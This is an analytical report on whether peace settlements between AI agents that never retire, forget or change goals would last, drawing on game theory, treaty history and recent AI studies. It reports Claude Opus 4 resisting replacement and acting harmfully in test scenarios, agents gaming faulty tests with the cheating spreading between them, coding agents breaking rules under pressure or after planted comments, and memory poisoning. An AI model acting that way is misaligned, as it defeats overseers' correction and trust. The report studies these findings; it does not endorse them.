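A developer can keep a retired model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds, so retirement need not destroy the model. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its released models for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and still offers it to paying users, but has not promised the same for other models (Anthropic, *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out, restored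 it after users objected, and removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

A retired model is therefore more like an exiled ruler than a dead one, except that it would not change while it was away. Anyone who reloaded the weights in twenty years would get the same model, with no knowledge of what had happened since. Human rivals have never had to consider that the other side might bring back a leader from a generation ago exactly as he was.

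Cost is another reason AI models stay in service only briefly. Anthropic retires old models because the cost of offering them rises roughly in proportion to their number. This reason would disappear if computing became cheap enough.

Claude Opus 4 also resisted replacement in fictional test scenarios. It argued for its continued existence, especially when the new model had different values, and resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario left it no other option. Fiora Starlight reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), an essay against retiring models, that newer Claude models object much less than older ones. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Whatever the cause, resistance to replacement, which would make turnover harder, has changed from one version to the next.

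### Whether its goals stay the same

An agent has stable goals if experience changes its methods but not what it is trying to achieve. Finnveden and colleagues divide the problem of keeping goals stable into storing a goal and acting on it.

Storage is the easier part. Suppose each stored digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping. If the owner keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong digit falls to about three in a million, or about one in a hundred million with five copies. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies should be far enough apart that one earthquake can't damage them all. The owner can also store the AI itself, not just a written rule. An institution could then reload the AI and ask what it would have wanted in a case it never foresaw, which nobody can ask the writers of an old treaty.

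Learning could change an AGI's goals even if it stored them without error. An AGI that kept its goals in a separate part of its design could learn new facts without changing those goals. Human values, however, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, any of which can shift with new experience. If AGI is similar, its goals could drift as it learns. The concepts in a goal could also change meaning. For example, an agent built in 1900 to defend a country's territory would later have had to decide whether that included the airspace.

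Finnveden and colleagues accept this objection but think an institution could work around it. Before an important decision, it could reload the original AI, brief several copies in different ways and follow the majority. Copies that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. They think an institution could probably eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to.

Voting among copies of an AI works well against random drift. If each of five copies has an independent 10% chance of shifting, a majority will shift less than 1% of the time. But copies of the same AI are likely to find the same arguments persuasive, and voting doesn't help if one argument shifts all five. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its systems away from such arguments and, in the extreme case, halt philosophy and technology altogether.

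An institution can safely stop learning only if it has no serious competitor, because an agent that stopped while an equal rival kept learning would fall behind. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power, so the argument for lasting goals is weaker for two rivals than for a single world power. MacAskill thinks two countries could have AGI enforce a treaty between them indefinitely, but each would have to verify that the other's military and police systems complied with it.

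Researchers have begun to measure goal drift in current agents, though over much shorter periods. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to run a simulated investment fund for maximum profit, and sent them messages in which supposed stakeholders pressed them to cut emissions instead. When an agent has invested its whole budget, its drift is the share of the budget that went against the assigned goal. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

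The experiment's 30-step runs are too short to reveal slow drift. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of drifting at each step, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no drift in any of the ten runs. Over 3,000 steps, the same agent would be 95% likely to drift.

The newer models did worse when they took over another model's work. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps and then handed its record to another model. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal on their own, but after the handover they continued GPT-4o-mini's drift away from it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

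In another test, Menon and colleagues kept the same model in charge but changed its goal after 15 steps from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. A version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched, as did the OpenAI and Google models. An old record can therefore lead an agent to keep following a policy after its owner has cancelled it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

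Some goals are also more stable than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily broke rules that conflicted with values they seemed to hold strongly, such as security and privacy, but rarely gave up those values when a rule supported them. Violations tended to increase over time under pressure, and comments planted in the code could provoke them. An agent might therefore keep a settlement until somebody, possibly a rival who wanted a breach, persuaded it that the terms threatened security.

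Other agents can also influence how an agent behaves. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing what their teammates did. Vaid traced this difference to a statement in the team instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Separately, among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

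These agents may have kept their goals and simply concluded that nobody enforced the rule. But the cheating carried over to new tasks, which suggests a more lasting change. It also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If each side of a settlement is a large team of agents, one bad example could change how a whole side behaves, even if its leader stays the same.

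In long simulated conversations, by contrast, values changed very little. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play people with assigned values and compared each character's first two conversations with its whole history. By a strict measure, 1.9% of the characters played by GPT-4o drifted, as did 6.4% of those played by Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model. However, nobody pressed these characters to change, and the models had trouble preserving moderate values.

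Goals can also vary between situations without changing over time. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training, which is meant to give a model the values its developer wants, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. After years of routine dealings with such an agent, a rival might see it act on quite different values in its first crisis and reasonably conclude that its goals had changed.

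This makes it harder to verify an agent's goals, which MacAskill's treaty would require. Inspectors could read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so inspectors may have to study the model's internal workings instead.

### What it remembers

An unforgetting agent keeps a complete record and uses it correctly. Computers are good at keeping records, but using them correctly is much harder.

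An agent's memory is a separate system that stores text and selects what to show the language model. The agent-building service that OpenAI released in September 2026 can continue a session across many exchanges, and since October its agents have been able to schedule their own follow-up work. To keep the session within what the model can read at once, the service condenses earlier material (compaction), which usually loses some of it.

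Garg, Song and Kolhe (2026), in *MemFail*, divide a memory system's work into summarising, storing and retrieving, each of which can fail differently. For instance, the summary may omit a detail that later matters, or the system may hold the right note but not find it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) shows that such faults can make an agent less reliable over time even when nobody has altered the model. The decline can be hard to notice because the replies still look well formed. It is sharp for facts the agent has to work out from other facts, such as a running total.

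Agents also keep relying on outdated information. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which later events make an earlier memory invalid. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old facts were still true, and they struggled to recognize that one change should also invalidate related memories. For example, if a user has moved to another city, memories of their gym and commute are out of date too.

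Better retrieval would not entirely solve this. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents cases in which an agent had the current fact in its context but still acted on the old one. How often this happens is uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed only modestly with the first about which failures were of this kind, and human reviewers counted fewer.

Human forgetting can help rivals because old wrongs come to matter less. When these memory systems fail, they could instead prolong a conflict. If an agent breaks an agreement in March, pays compensation in April and keeps its word from then on, a rival with a faulty memory might retain the breach and overlook the payment. A summary might also record that the other side cheated but omit the mistake that provoked it. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this kind of partial memory keeps conflict spirals going.

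An outsider could even create a grudge by tampering with an agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists research on memory poisoning, in which an attacker inserts false or harmful material into what an agent remembers.

### Who the party to a settlement is

Whether launching a new version every few weeks counts as very rapid turnover depends on who made the settlement. That party could be the running copy that negotiated the terms, or the model version, which may have thousands of copies running at once. It could be a lineage, a series of versions in which each takes over the role, records or commitments of the one before. It could also be the company or state that owns the agent.

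Suppose two shipping companies, A and B, want the same berth at a port, and on 1 June 2026 their AI agents agree to use it on alternate days. A's agent runs on "chat-latest", a name that OpenAI points at the newest model in ChatGPT (although OpenAI advises businesses to choose a specific version). OpenAI pointed the name at a new model on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A's agent keeps the same instructions and records throughout. On 10 August it takes the berth on B's day, and B refuses to share it while the culprit remains in charge.

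| Party to the settlement | Changes of party, June to October | When B's refusal ends |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | One each time a copy shuts down | When that copy shuts down, perhaps the same day |
| Model version | Three | 7 October |
| Lineage | None | When A abandons the agent and its records |
| Company A | None | No end in sight |

If the party is the model version, B's refusal lasts 58 days. A could end it sooner by switching to another model, which takes almost no effort, so the threat of punishment would hardly deter A.

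Human leaders who were very easy to replace would pose the same problem, but in McGillivray and Smith's theory those leaders cooperate because they value office. A model that doesn't mind being replaced lacks that reason to cooperate, so leader-specific punishment might fail against the newer Claude models that Starlight describes, which object less to retirement.

B would have better reasons to treat the lineage as the party. The new version has the old one's records, and in experiments by Menon and colleagues, several models that inherited a record of bad conduct continued it. But Affonso found that versions can differ greatly in how much they cooperate. So B can't assume that a new version is innocent, or that it will behave like its predecessor.

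Derek Parfit held that what matters in a person's survival is the connection between their earlier and later memories, intentions and character, and that such connections come in degrees. Holden Karnofsky applies the same idea to digital people in *What counts as death?*. It seems to fit a lineage too, since each version resembles the last to some extent. But B has to either share the berth or refuse, so the companies would do better to state in the agreement who is bound by it, as lawyers once did with personal and real treaties.

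For most agents in 2026, the company is the most sensible answer, because it can retrain the agent, erase its records or overrule it. Governments can in turn overrule companies. The US government pulled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the month it launched, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). By December, Anthropic listed the model as active again.

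When the party to a dispute is a company or a state, people still make the decisions, and they retire, lose elections and die. The evidence about human leaders therefore still largely applies, however long the agents run. It would stop applying if the owners let an agent settle disputes without their approval, or could no longer overrule it.

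## What changes when neither rival will ever be replaced

Suppose two AI agents last indefinitely, keep the same goals and forget nothing, and nobody can overrule them. If the argument about rulers' deaths is right, a settlement between them would be less safe than the human record suggests. The most serious objection is that they can change its terms without a death. They can talk at any time, and if a new division is better for both than a war, they can agree on it the same day.

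In the earlier example, two rivals split a prize of 100 equally, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war costs each of them 10. If A's chance of winning rises by 2 percentage points a year, the value of war to A rises from 40 to 50 in five years. A gets 50 from the settlement, so after that it would rather fight than keep the old terms.

Between states ruled by people, a change of leader might lead to a revision of the terms in time. In a pair of ordinary states, one or the other changes leader about every two years. If one change in four brings in somebody willing to revise the terms, a chance to do so comes once in eight years on average. If these chances come at random, the probability of none in five years is e^(−5/8), or 54%, so the probability of at least one in that period is only 46%.

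A review every four years always comes before either side would gain more from war than from the current split. At the first review, war is worth 48 to A, so A still prefers the old split. The two sides can then move to 58 for A and 42 for B, the middle of the new bargaining range. That split is safe until year 9, and the next review is in year 8.

One objection is that agents who can talk at any time need neither a succession nor a review to renegotiate. This is right as long as power shifts slowly and both sides can see it. In year 6, for example, war is worth 52 to A and 28 to B. If B hands over 2 more, it keeps 48, far more than the 28 it would get by fighting.

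However, talks of this kind change the terms only under threat. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) models two countries that want opposite changes to an agreement. Neither accepts the other's proposal unless the other would walk away if refused. In the example, B can keep refusing A's requests for five years because A would still rather have 50 than fight. B gives way only when A is ready to go to war, and at that point a misjudgment by either side could start one.

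A new leader can reopen terms even if the balance of power has not changed. In one of Melnick and Smith's examples, a dovish leader would concede two thirds of what a foreign power wants, and a hawk only one third. A hawk who inherits the dove's deal can credibly threaten to leave it, and so demand better terms. The threat may also end the deal, as in 2018, when Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement that Barack Obama's government had made with Iran. Between agents that never change, only a change in circumstances can reopen the terms. An agent that resented its initial share of 41 could be stuck with it for as long as the balance of power stayed the same.

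### When power shifts too fast for talks

Powell argued that a bargain is possible even when the stakes are indivisible. He also showed that open talks can fail when power shifts quickly. In his model, two sides divide a new prize every year and cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can start a war that fixes the shares permanently but destroys part of every later prize.

Suppose A and B have even odds this year, but A's chance of winning will jump to 80% next year and stay there. If B attacks now, it can expect 40 a year, which is worth 400 at the earlier discount factor of 0.9. If B waits, A could get 70 a year by fighting, so B can expect at most 30 a year from next year on. Even if A gives B all of this year's prize, waiting is worth only 100 + 9 × 30 = 370 to B, so B attacks.

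In general, war follows if the rise in what the growing side can secure by force is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. With these numbers, B attacks if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than

(60 − 40δ)/δ

percentage points, where δ is the discount factor. At δ = 0.9 the threshold is about 27 points. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, gives the condition in a more general form that also covers coups and civil wars.

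The speed of the change matters more than its size. If A gained the same 30 points over fifteen years, B would lose only a little each year by waiting, and A could give B enough to make up for that loss.

Long-lived agents may be more exposed to this problem than people, because they have reason to be patient. Here patience makes B care more about decades of bad terms, though it usually helps cooperation. As δ approaches 1, the threshold falls towards 20 points. At δ = 0.5 it would be 80 points, and A can't gain more than 50, so B would never attack for this reason.

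Replacing either side's leader would not solve the problem, because whoever led A next year would have the same reason to use its new strength. An AI agent's strength could jump if its owner doubled its computing power or connected it to new weapons.

Clifton suggests that the growing side could commit not to become much stronger, or to compensate the other side (*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's 2022 series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*). In the example, A could keep the equal split this year and promise B 39 a year afterwards. Peace would then be worth 50 + 9 × 39 = 401 to B, just more than B would get by attacking. It would be worth 599 to A, which would get 400 from a war now.

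A rival that makes a promise needs some way to make it binding. AGIs may be better at this than governments, because they could let a rival inspect copies of them to see what they are committed to. They could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty, though they would then be choosing to be replaced.

### What could still block a revision

Some human obstacles to peace would disappear. An agent that nobody can remove has no office to protect, so it has no reason to gamble on a losing war like the culpable leaders Croco describes. It also has no supporting coalition to satisfy. But at least four other obstacles could remain.

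Fear of looking weak to third parties can make a rival fight when it would otherwise concede. In year 6 of the first example, B ends up 20 better off if it concedes 2 to A than if it fights. But if four other rivals saw the concession and each then extracted 6, B would lose another 24, so it would rather fight A. A government with a reputation for weakness can hope that others will judge its next leader afresh, but a permanent agent would keep that reputation indefinitely. The danger is smaller if the other rivals can see that A has grown stronger, because they then learn little from B's concession about how B would treat them.

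Binding commitments are a second obstacle. Suppose B must decide before talks begin whether to bind itself to accept nothing less than 55. If A has not bound itself, B gets 55 instead of 50. If A has also bound itself to 55, they fight and B gets 40 instead of the 45 it would have got by staying flexible. B stands to gain or lose 5, so it should bind itself if it thinks the chance that A has done so is below half. If A reasons the same way, they demand 110 between them and go to war.

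Clifton points out that better ways of making commitments don't remove this danger, because each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. Better methods could even increase the danger. Yet the ability to make unbreakable promises would also prevent the kind of war Powell describes. A permanent agent's rash vow also can't lapse through the agent's death, as a human ruler's may.

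The agents could avoid some of these wars by agreeing beforehand on what to do if their commitments clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who each submit a computer program that can read the other's code. In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their employers, with these payoffs:

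| Outcome | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each assistant insists on its own employer's favourite slot, the meeting doesn't happen. A renegotiating program first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, such as slot 3, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original instructions.

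A player might refuse to renegotiate for fear of losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will prefer some renegotiating program to one that never renegotiates, provided the player is certain that the other side won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and breaks ties in favour of renegotiating. With a more flexible program and similar assumptions, each player can also secure at least the lowest payoff it would get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 instead of 0.

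For rivals dividing a prize, this guarantee may be worth nothing. In the example with even odds, the worst peaceful split that either side would accept gives it 40, which is no better than war. The agents might still agree on something better, such as a lottery suggested by DiGiovanni and colleagues that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won a war. At even odds this is worth 50 to each side, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will choose it.

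The method also requires each side to read the other's code accurately. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code or commitment strategies may be impractical. The objection seems strong for military rivals, because code that shows what an agent will accept may also show how to attack it.

A third obstacle is private information. An agent can remember the past perfectly and still not know what new weapons its rival has. Suppose B knows it has a 70% chance of winning, but A thinks B's chance is probably 50%. A offers 40, but war is worth 60 to B, so they fight. B could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point that A could exploit. If revealing the weak point would hurt B more than a better offer would help it, B will keep the inspectors out.

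*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses a similar example and proposes a solution. B's program reveals B's secrets if A's program is committed to a fair division and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes A. With such programs, rivals can in theory reach any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure while being punished, so they can avoid every war caused only by private information.

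DiGiovanni and Clifton describe an ideal, and wrote in 2023 that no system at the time had these abilities. Clifton adds that AI systems might learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to inspect each other. An agent could also need time to make itself easier to inspect, and a rival would use that time to get ahead. Very complex agents may never become fully inspectable if the only way to find out how willing they are to fight is to run a simulation that takes a lot of computing power.

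### Agents trained to resent

The last obstacle is spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines it as wanting another agent's wishes to be frustrated for its own sake. A vengeful agent wants this only for those it thinks have wronged it.

Suppose A is spiteful and counts each unit B has as a loss of half a unit to itself. At even odds, war gives each side 40, so A values war at 40 − 0.5 × 40 = 20. A values an equal split at 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, so it prefers peace. But if A's chance of winning rises by 2 percentage points a year, war brings A more and B less. After *t* years A values war at 20 + 3*t*, which passes 25 after 20 months. Without spite, A would not prefer war to the same split until five years had passed.

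If both agents are equally spiteful, the initial bargaining range shrinks from 20 points to less than 7. If each cares as much about the other's losses as about its own gains, both will accept only an exactly equal split.

Macé and colleagues describe several ways training could produce spite. If developers keep whichever agent scores highest relative to the others, harming a competitor works as well as improving. An agent that learns from people may copy their desire for revenge. A reputation for spite can also benefit an agent, because others give way to one that seems willing to accept losses in order to hurt them.

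Training may also fail to correct an excessive threat. If every agent in training threatens endless retaliation and the threat works, no agent has to carry it out, so the agents never learn that it is too harsh. They might carry it out for the first time in a real dispute. Macé and colleagues also expect spite to last, because agents will generally try to preserve their own preferences.

The evidence on whether language models retaliate is mixed. In an example from *neuralFOMO* (2025), Qwen-3-30B gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after an aggressive move. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), by contrast, models punished in one round were hardly more or less likely to punish in the next.

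The models in the second study were not vengeful, but being able to punish each other did not make them more cooperative either. When players could punish each other, people contributed about twelve tokens more to a common fund in the final round, while the models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. Rivals that don't retaliate avoid feuds, but they may also have no way to deter a breach.

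### Why easy fresh starts weaken threats

If two agents can renegotiate whenever both gain, they can also agree to overlook a broken promise. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, showed why this is a problem. Suppose A cheats in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, where each side gets 3 a year when both cooperate and 2 when neither does. B is supposed to stop cooperating for two years. But as soon as the punishment begins, both would gain by cancelling it. If A expects this, it can cheat and collect its extra 1 without being punished.

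A ruler's death also gives rivals a fresh start, but a ruler who wants to cheat can't get one on request. If agents are always ready to start afresh, one that wants to cheat can choose when the fresh start happens. So the readiness to talk that protects a settlement from slow changes in power can also make the settlement easier to break.

Farrell and Maskin solve this with a punishment that the victim has no reason to cancel. After cheating, A must cooperate for a year while B does not, so B gets 4 and A gets 1. A therefore gets 2 less next year than if it had not cheated. That loss is worth 1.8 today, which outweighs the gain of 1 from cheating. A has reason to accept the punishment because refusing only postpones it. Accepting gives A 1 this year and 3 the next, while refusing gives it 2 this year and 1 the next.

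This punishment works like compensation, and it lets the agents handle a breach separately from a complaint about the terms. If A breaks an outdated settlement in year 6, B can insist on compensation for the breach and still agree to a new division.

Such punishments are not always available. In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, two firms keep prices high by threatening to punish any price cut. If they can renegotiate, the arrangement works only if each firm gets at least about 32% of the profit. To punish a firm with a smaller share, the other firm would have to cut its prices so far that it would rather forgive. A very unequal settlement between AI agents could be hard to enforce for the same reason. In another game, a variant of stone-scissors-paper, no threat survives renegotiation.

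Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2018), in *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, found a mistake in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and fixed it by making the conditions slightly stricter. The prisoner's dilemma example doesn't depend on that proof, because it can be checked from the payoffs alone that each side would rather go along with the punishment.

### What permanent rivals gain

Permanent rivals avoid the dangers of succession. Neither side has a newcomer to test, so the turnover trap disappears, and neither has to attack a dovish rival before a hawk replaces it. An agent that never leaves also has no final year in which to cheat without consequences.

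Permanent agents also have more to lose if cooperation ends. Suppose that cheating ends cooperation for good and the cheat loses 1 in every later year. With a yearly discount factor of δ = 0.9, a permanent agent will cheat only for a gain of more than 9. A human leader with the same δ who has a 75% chance of surviving each year in office, and cares only about that time, will cheat for any gain above about 2.

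*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) suggests that keeping the same rival can make competitors less aggressive. In the experiment, pairs of software agents set prices in a simulated market. Some always faced the same competitor, while others got a randomly chosen one after each episode. On a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly, agents with a permanent competitor scored 0.27 higher on average, and they scored higher in all twenty paired runs.

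Prices rose even when the agents could not see each other's prices and so could not punish a cut. Arslan and colleagues think the agents' profit estimates may have risen together. When one agent tries a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it is charging, and both learn that their current prices are profitable. Their tests fit this explanation but don't establish it.

A simple learning table set the prices in the main experiment, so the result may not extend to more capable agents. In a test on language models, two Qwen2.5 models showed the effect when they could not see the rival's price, but Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B did not show it. Such a peace might also harm outsiders, as consumers lose when competitors stop undercutting each other. Two permanent agents could likewise keep the peace by dividing up something that belonged to neither of them.

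### What permanent rivals lose

When neither rival will ever be replaced, neither can wait for a milder successor. In the example based on Schub's argument, a state puts up with an expensive peace only if the chance of a milder rival next year is above one in nine. That chance is zero against an agent that will never be replaced or change its goals, so the state does better to attack unless the two agree to spend less on arms.

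Early mistakes also last longer. As in the limited-memory model, even full records may not correct a misreading at first contact. Early commitments could be worse, because a perfect record of a commitment doesn't make it less binding. Clifton therefore thinks it is important that the first AGIs avoid locking in catastrophic commitments before they have had time to think about how to bargain.

The first division of the prize may also be hard to undo. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill suggests that if defence becomes much easier than attack, whoever holds a star system at the start could keep it indefinitely. Better forecasting would also reduce the chance that anyone loses influence by mistake. Both changes could prevent wars, but they would make an unfair first division harder to change.

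The main human mechanisms would therefore fare as follows:

| Among people | Between permanent agents |
|---|---|
| A successor revises outdated terms | Open talks can do this if power shifts slowly |
| A ruler's rash commitment lapses at death | Lost, unless the commitment allows for revision |
| A punishment ends when the culprit leaves | Lost, but a fixed term or compensation can replace it |
| Grievances fade as people die | Lost if spite is part of the agent's goals |
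| States put up with a rival who will soon be gone | Lost |
| Leaders fight on to keep their jobs | Gone |
| Rivals test new leaders | Gone |
| Departing leaders cheat | Gone |

Permanent rivals could be less likely to fight than states whose leaders change, and still spend more time at war on average. Suppose two states have 25 changes of leader in fifty years, and each change has a 1% chance of starting a four-year conflict. The chance of at least one conflict is 22%, but the states spend an average of only one year in conflict. Now suppose two permanent agents have a 10% chance of starting with incompatible commitments, in which case they fight for all fifty years, and otherwise they never fight. They are less than half as likely to have a conflict, but they spend an average of five years in conflict. To bring that average down to one year, they would have to reduce the chance of starting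 with incompatible commitments to 2%.

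## Replacing death and forgetting with rules

Rivals who never die could agree on rules that have some of the effects that death and forgetting have among people. The simplest is an expiry date, and Thomas Jefferson calculated one from how long people live.

### Laws that expire with their makers

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter from September 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation can bind the next. He reasoned that if a whole generation came of age on one day and died on another, its laws and debts would end with it. Real generations overlap, so he tried to work out when most of the adults who had accepted a law would be dead.

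Jefferson took the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths and imagined a society with that many births a year, whose people died at the ages in the table. Half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should lapse after 19 years. He hoped the limit on debt would also discourage war by making lenders more cautious.

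Jefferson expected the objection that people can always repeal a bad law. He answered that factions, bribery and unequal representation often block a repeal that most people want. If a law has an expiry date, the people who want to keep it have to act. Expiry dates would also help permanent rivals, since the side that benefits from outdated terms could no longer keep them just by refusing to talk.

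But Jefferson's calculation gives no expiry date for agents that never die, because those who accepted the terms never become a minority. These agents would need to base the date on how fast power shifts, as with the four-year review in the earlier example.

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison warned that a government that had to be renewed by a fixed date might lapse before anyone renewed it. If property laws lapsed too, he expected "most violent struggles" between people who wanted the old arrangements back and people who wanted new ones. He also thought property would lose value as the date approached. Madison preferred to assume that people accept a law if they don't object to it, though he liked Jefferson's principle as a curb on unfair burdens.

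He also thought some debts should outlast the people who took them on. A debt that pays for resisting a conquest benefits people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to repay it.

Permanent agents would face a similar problem with long promises. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, A could prevent an attack by promising B 39 a year forever, when A could otherwise hold B to 30. If the promise lapsed after 19 years, peace would be worth only about 390 to B, less than the 400 it could expect from attacking now, so A would have to promise 41 a year. With a four-year limit, A would have to promise 56, more than B had before the shift. Expiry dates therefore help when power changes slowly, but when it changes fast they raise the yearly amount needed to keep the peace.

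### Treaties with an end date

Governments often put end dates in treaties. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied 234 randomly selected agreements from 1925 to 2004 and found that most had a limited term. Her book *The Continent of International Law* puts the share at over 80% for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. Both sides could sign because the agreement ran for a limited time. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%. Koremenos argues that we should judge such arrangements by how long the cooperation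 lasts, not by how long any one agreement does. In this report's sense, the coffee producers kept a stable peace even though its terms changed.

A limited term may also make a deal easier to reach, because a bad bargain does less harm if it ends soon. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements with one. However, governments may choose open-ended terms for subjects that are already harder to negotiate.

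An agreement's term can also be too short. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* models agreements that states renegotiate as they learn who gains from them. It finds that random variation in the results makes renegotiating less worthwhile. After one bad harvest, for example, a coffee exporter can't tell whether its quota is wrong or it was unlucky.

The best-known treaty with an end date is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and bars most of its members from acquiring them. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent. According to Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*, West Germany feared falling behind in technology, and Switzerland thought nuclear science was changing too unpredictably for a permanent commitment. Italy's representative said that an "iron corset" that could not adjust to history might burst. Under the compromise,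 a conference would decide by majority after 25 years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

States without nuclear weapons hoped to use the 1995 conference to demand disarmament in return for an extension, but the United States won an indefinite and unconditional one. The nuclear states made some non-binding promises about disarmament. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) attributes the American success to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which left the United States without an equal in power. Onderco gives more credit to the help of American allies and partners, though Craig and colleagues think the United States had that help largely because it was dominant.

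The date therefore reopened the bargain when the strongest party was far stronger than at the signing. States that had counted on the date for leverage lost the argument, and under a permanent treaty they would not get another chance.

The NPT also left some doubt about what would happen if the conference failed to decide. Thomas Graham, general counsel of the American arms control agency, argued in 1989 that the treaty would simply continue. Others feared that a deadlock would make it unclear whether the treaty still applied. Two rivals would have a worse problem, since they cannot settle a disagreement by majority vote. If the old terms continue by default, the side that benefits from them can block any change. If the terms lapse, the rivals have the gap that Madison feared. They could avoid both outcomes by naming an arbitrator or a formula in advance.

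Permanence may have protected the NPT since 1995. Its review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without agreement. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran that Iran would not accept. If the treaty had needed renewal at each conference, a quarrel like this could have ended it. But governments may also find it easier to let a review fail when the treaty will survive.

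### Why a known date invites a struggle

If the terms depend on each side's strength on a known date, both sides have reason to build up their strength just before it. Suppose two rivals share a prize worth 100 a year, and every four years they reset the shares to match each side's chance of winning a war at that moment. By spending 10 on arms just before the review, one side can raise its chance by 5 percentage points. Its military advantage soon fades, but it keeps the extra 5 a year until the next review. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66) = 15.5, which is more than the 10 it spent.

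The other side has the same reason to arm. If both arm, the division stays the same and each has wasted 10. Each may also mistake the other's build-up for preparations to attack. Reviews every two years would remove the temptation to arm, since the extra share would be worth only about 8.6. With a 25-year term it would be worth about 42, so the rivals would struggle much harder, though less often.

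They could instead hold a public lottery each year with a one-in-four chance of a review. Reviews would still come every four years on average, but arms bought in any one year would probably go to waste, so the same spending would be worth only about 3.5. But a review might come too late. The chance of having none in five years is 24%, and in the earlier example the equal split lasted only five years before A preferred war.

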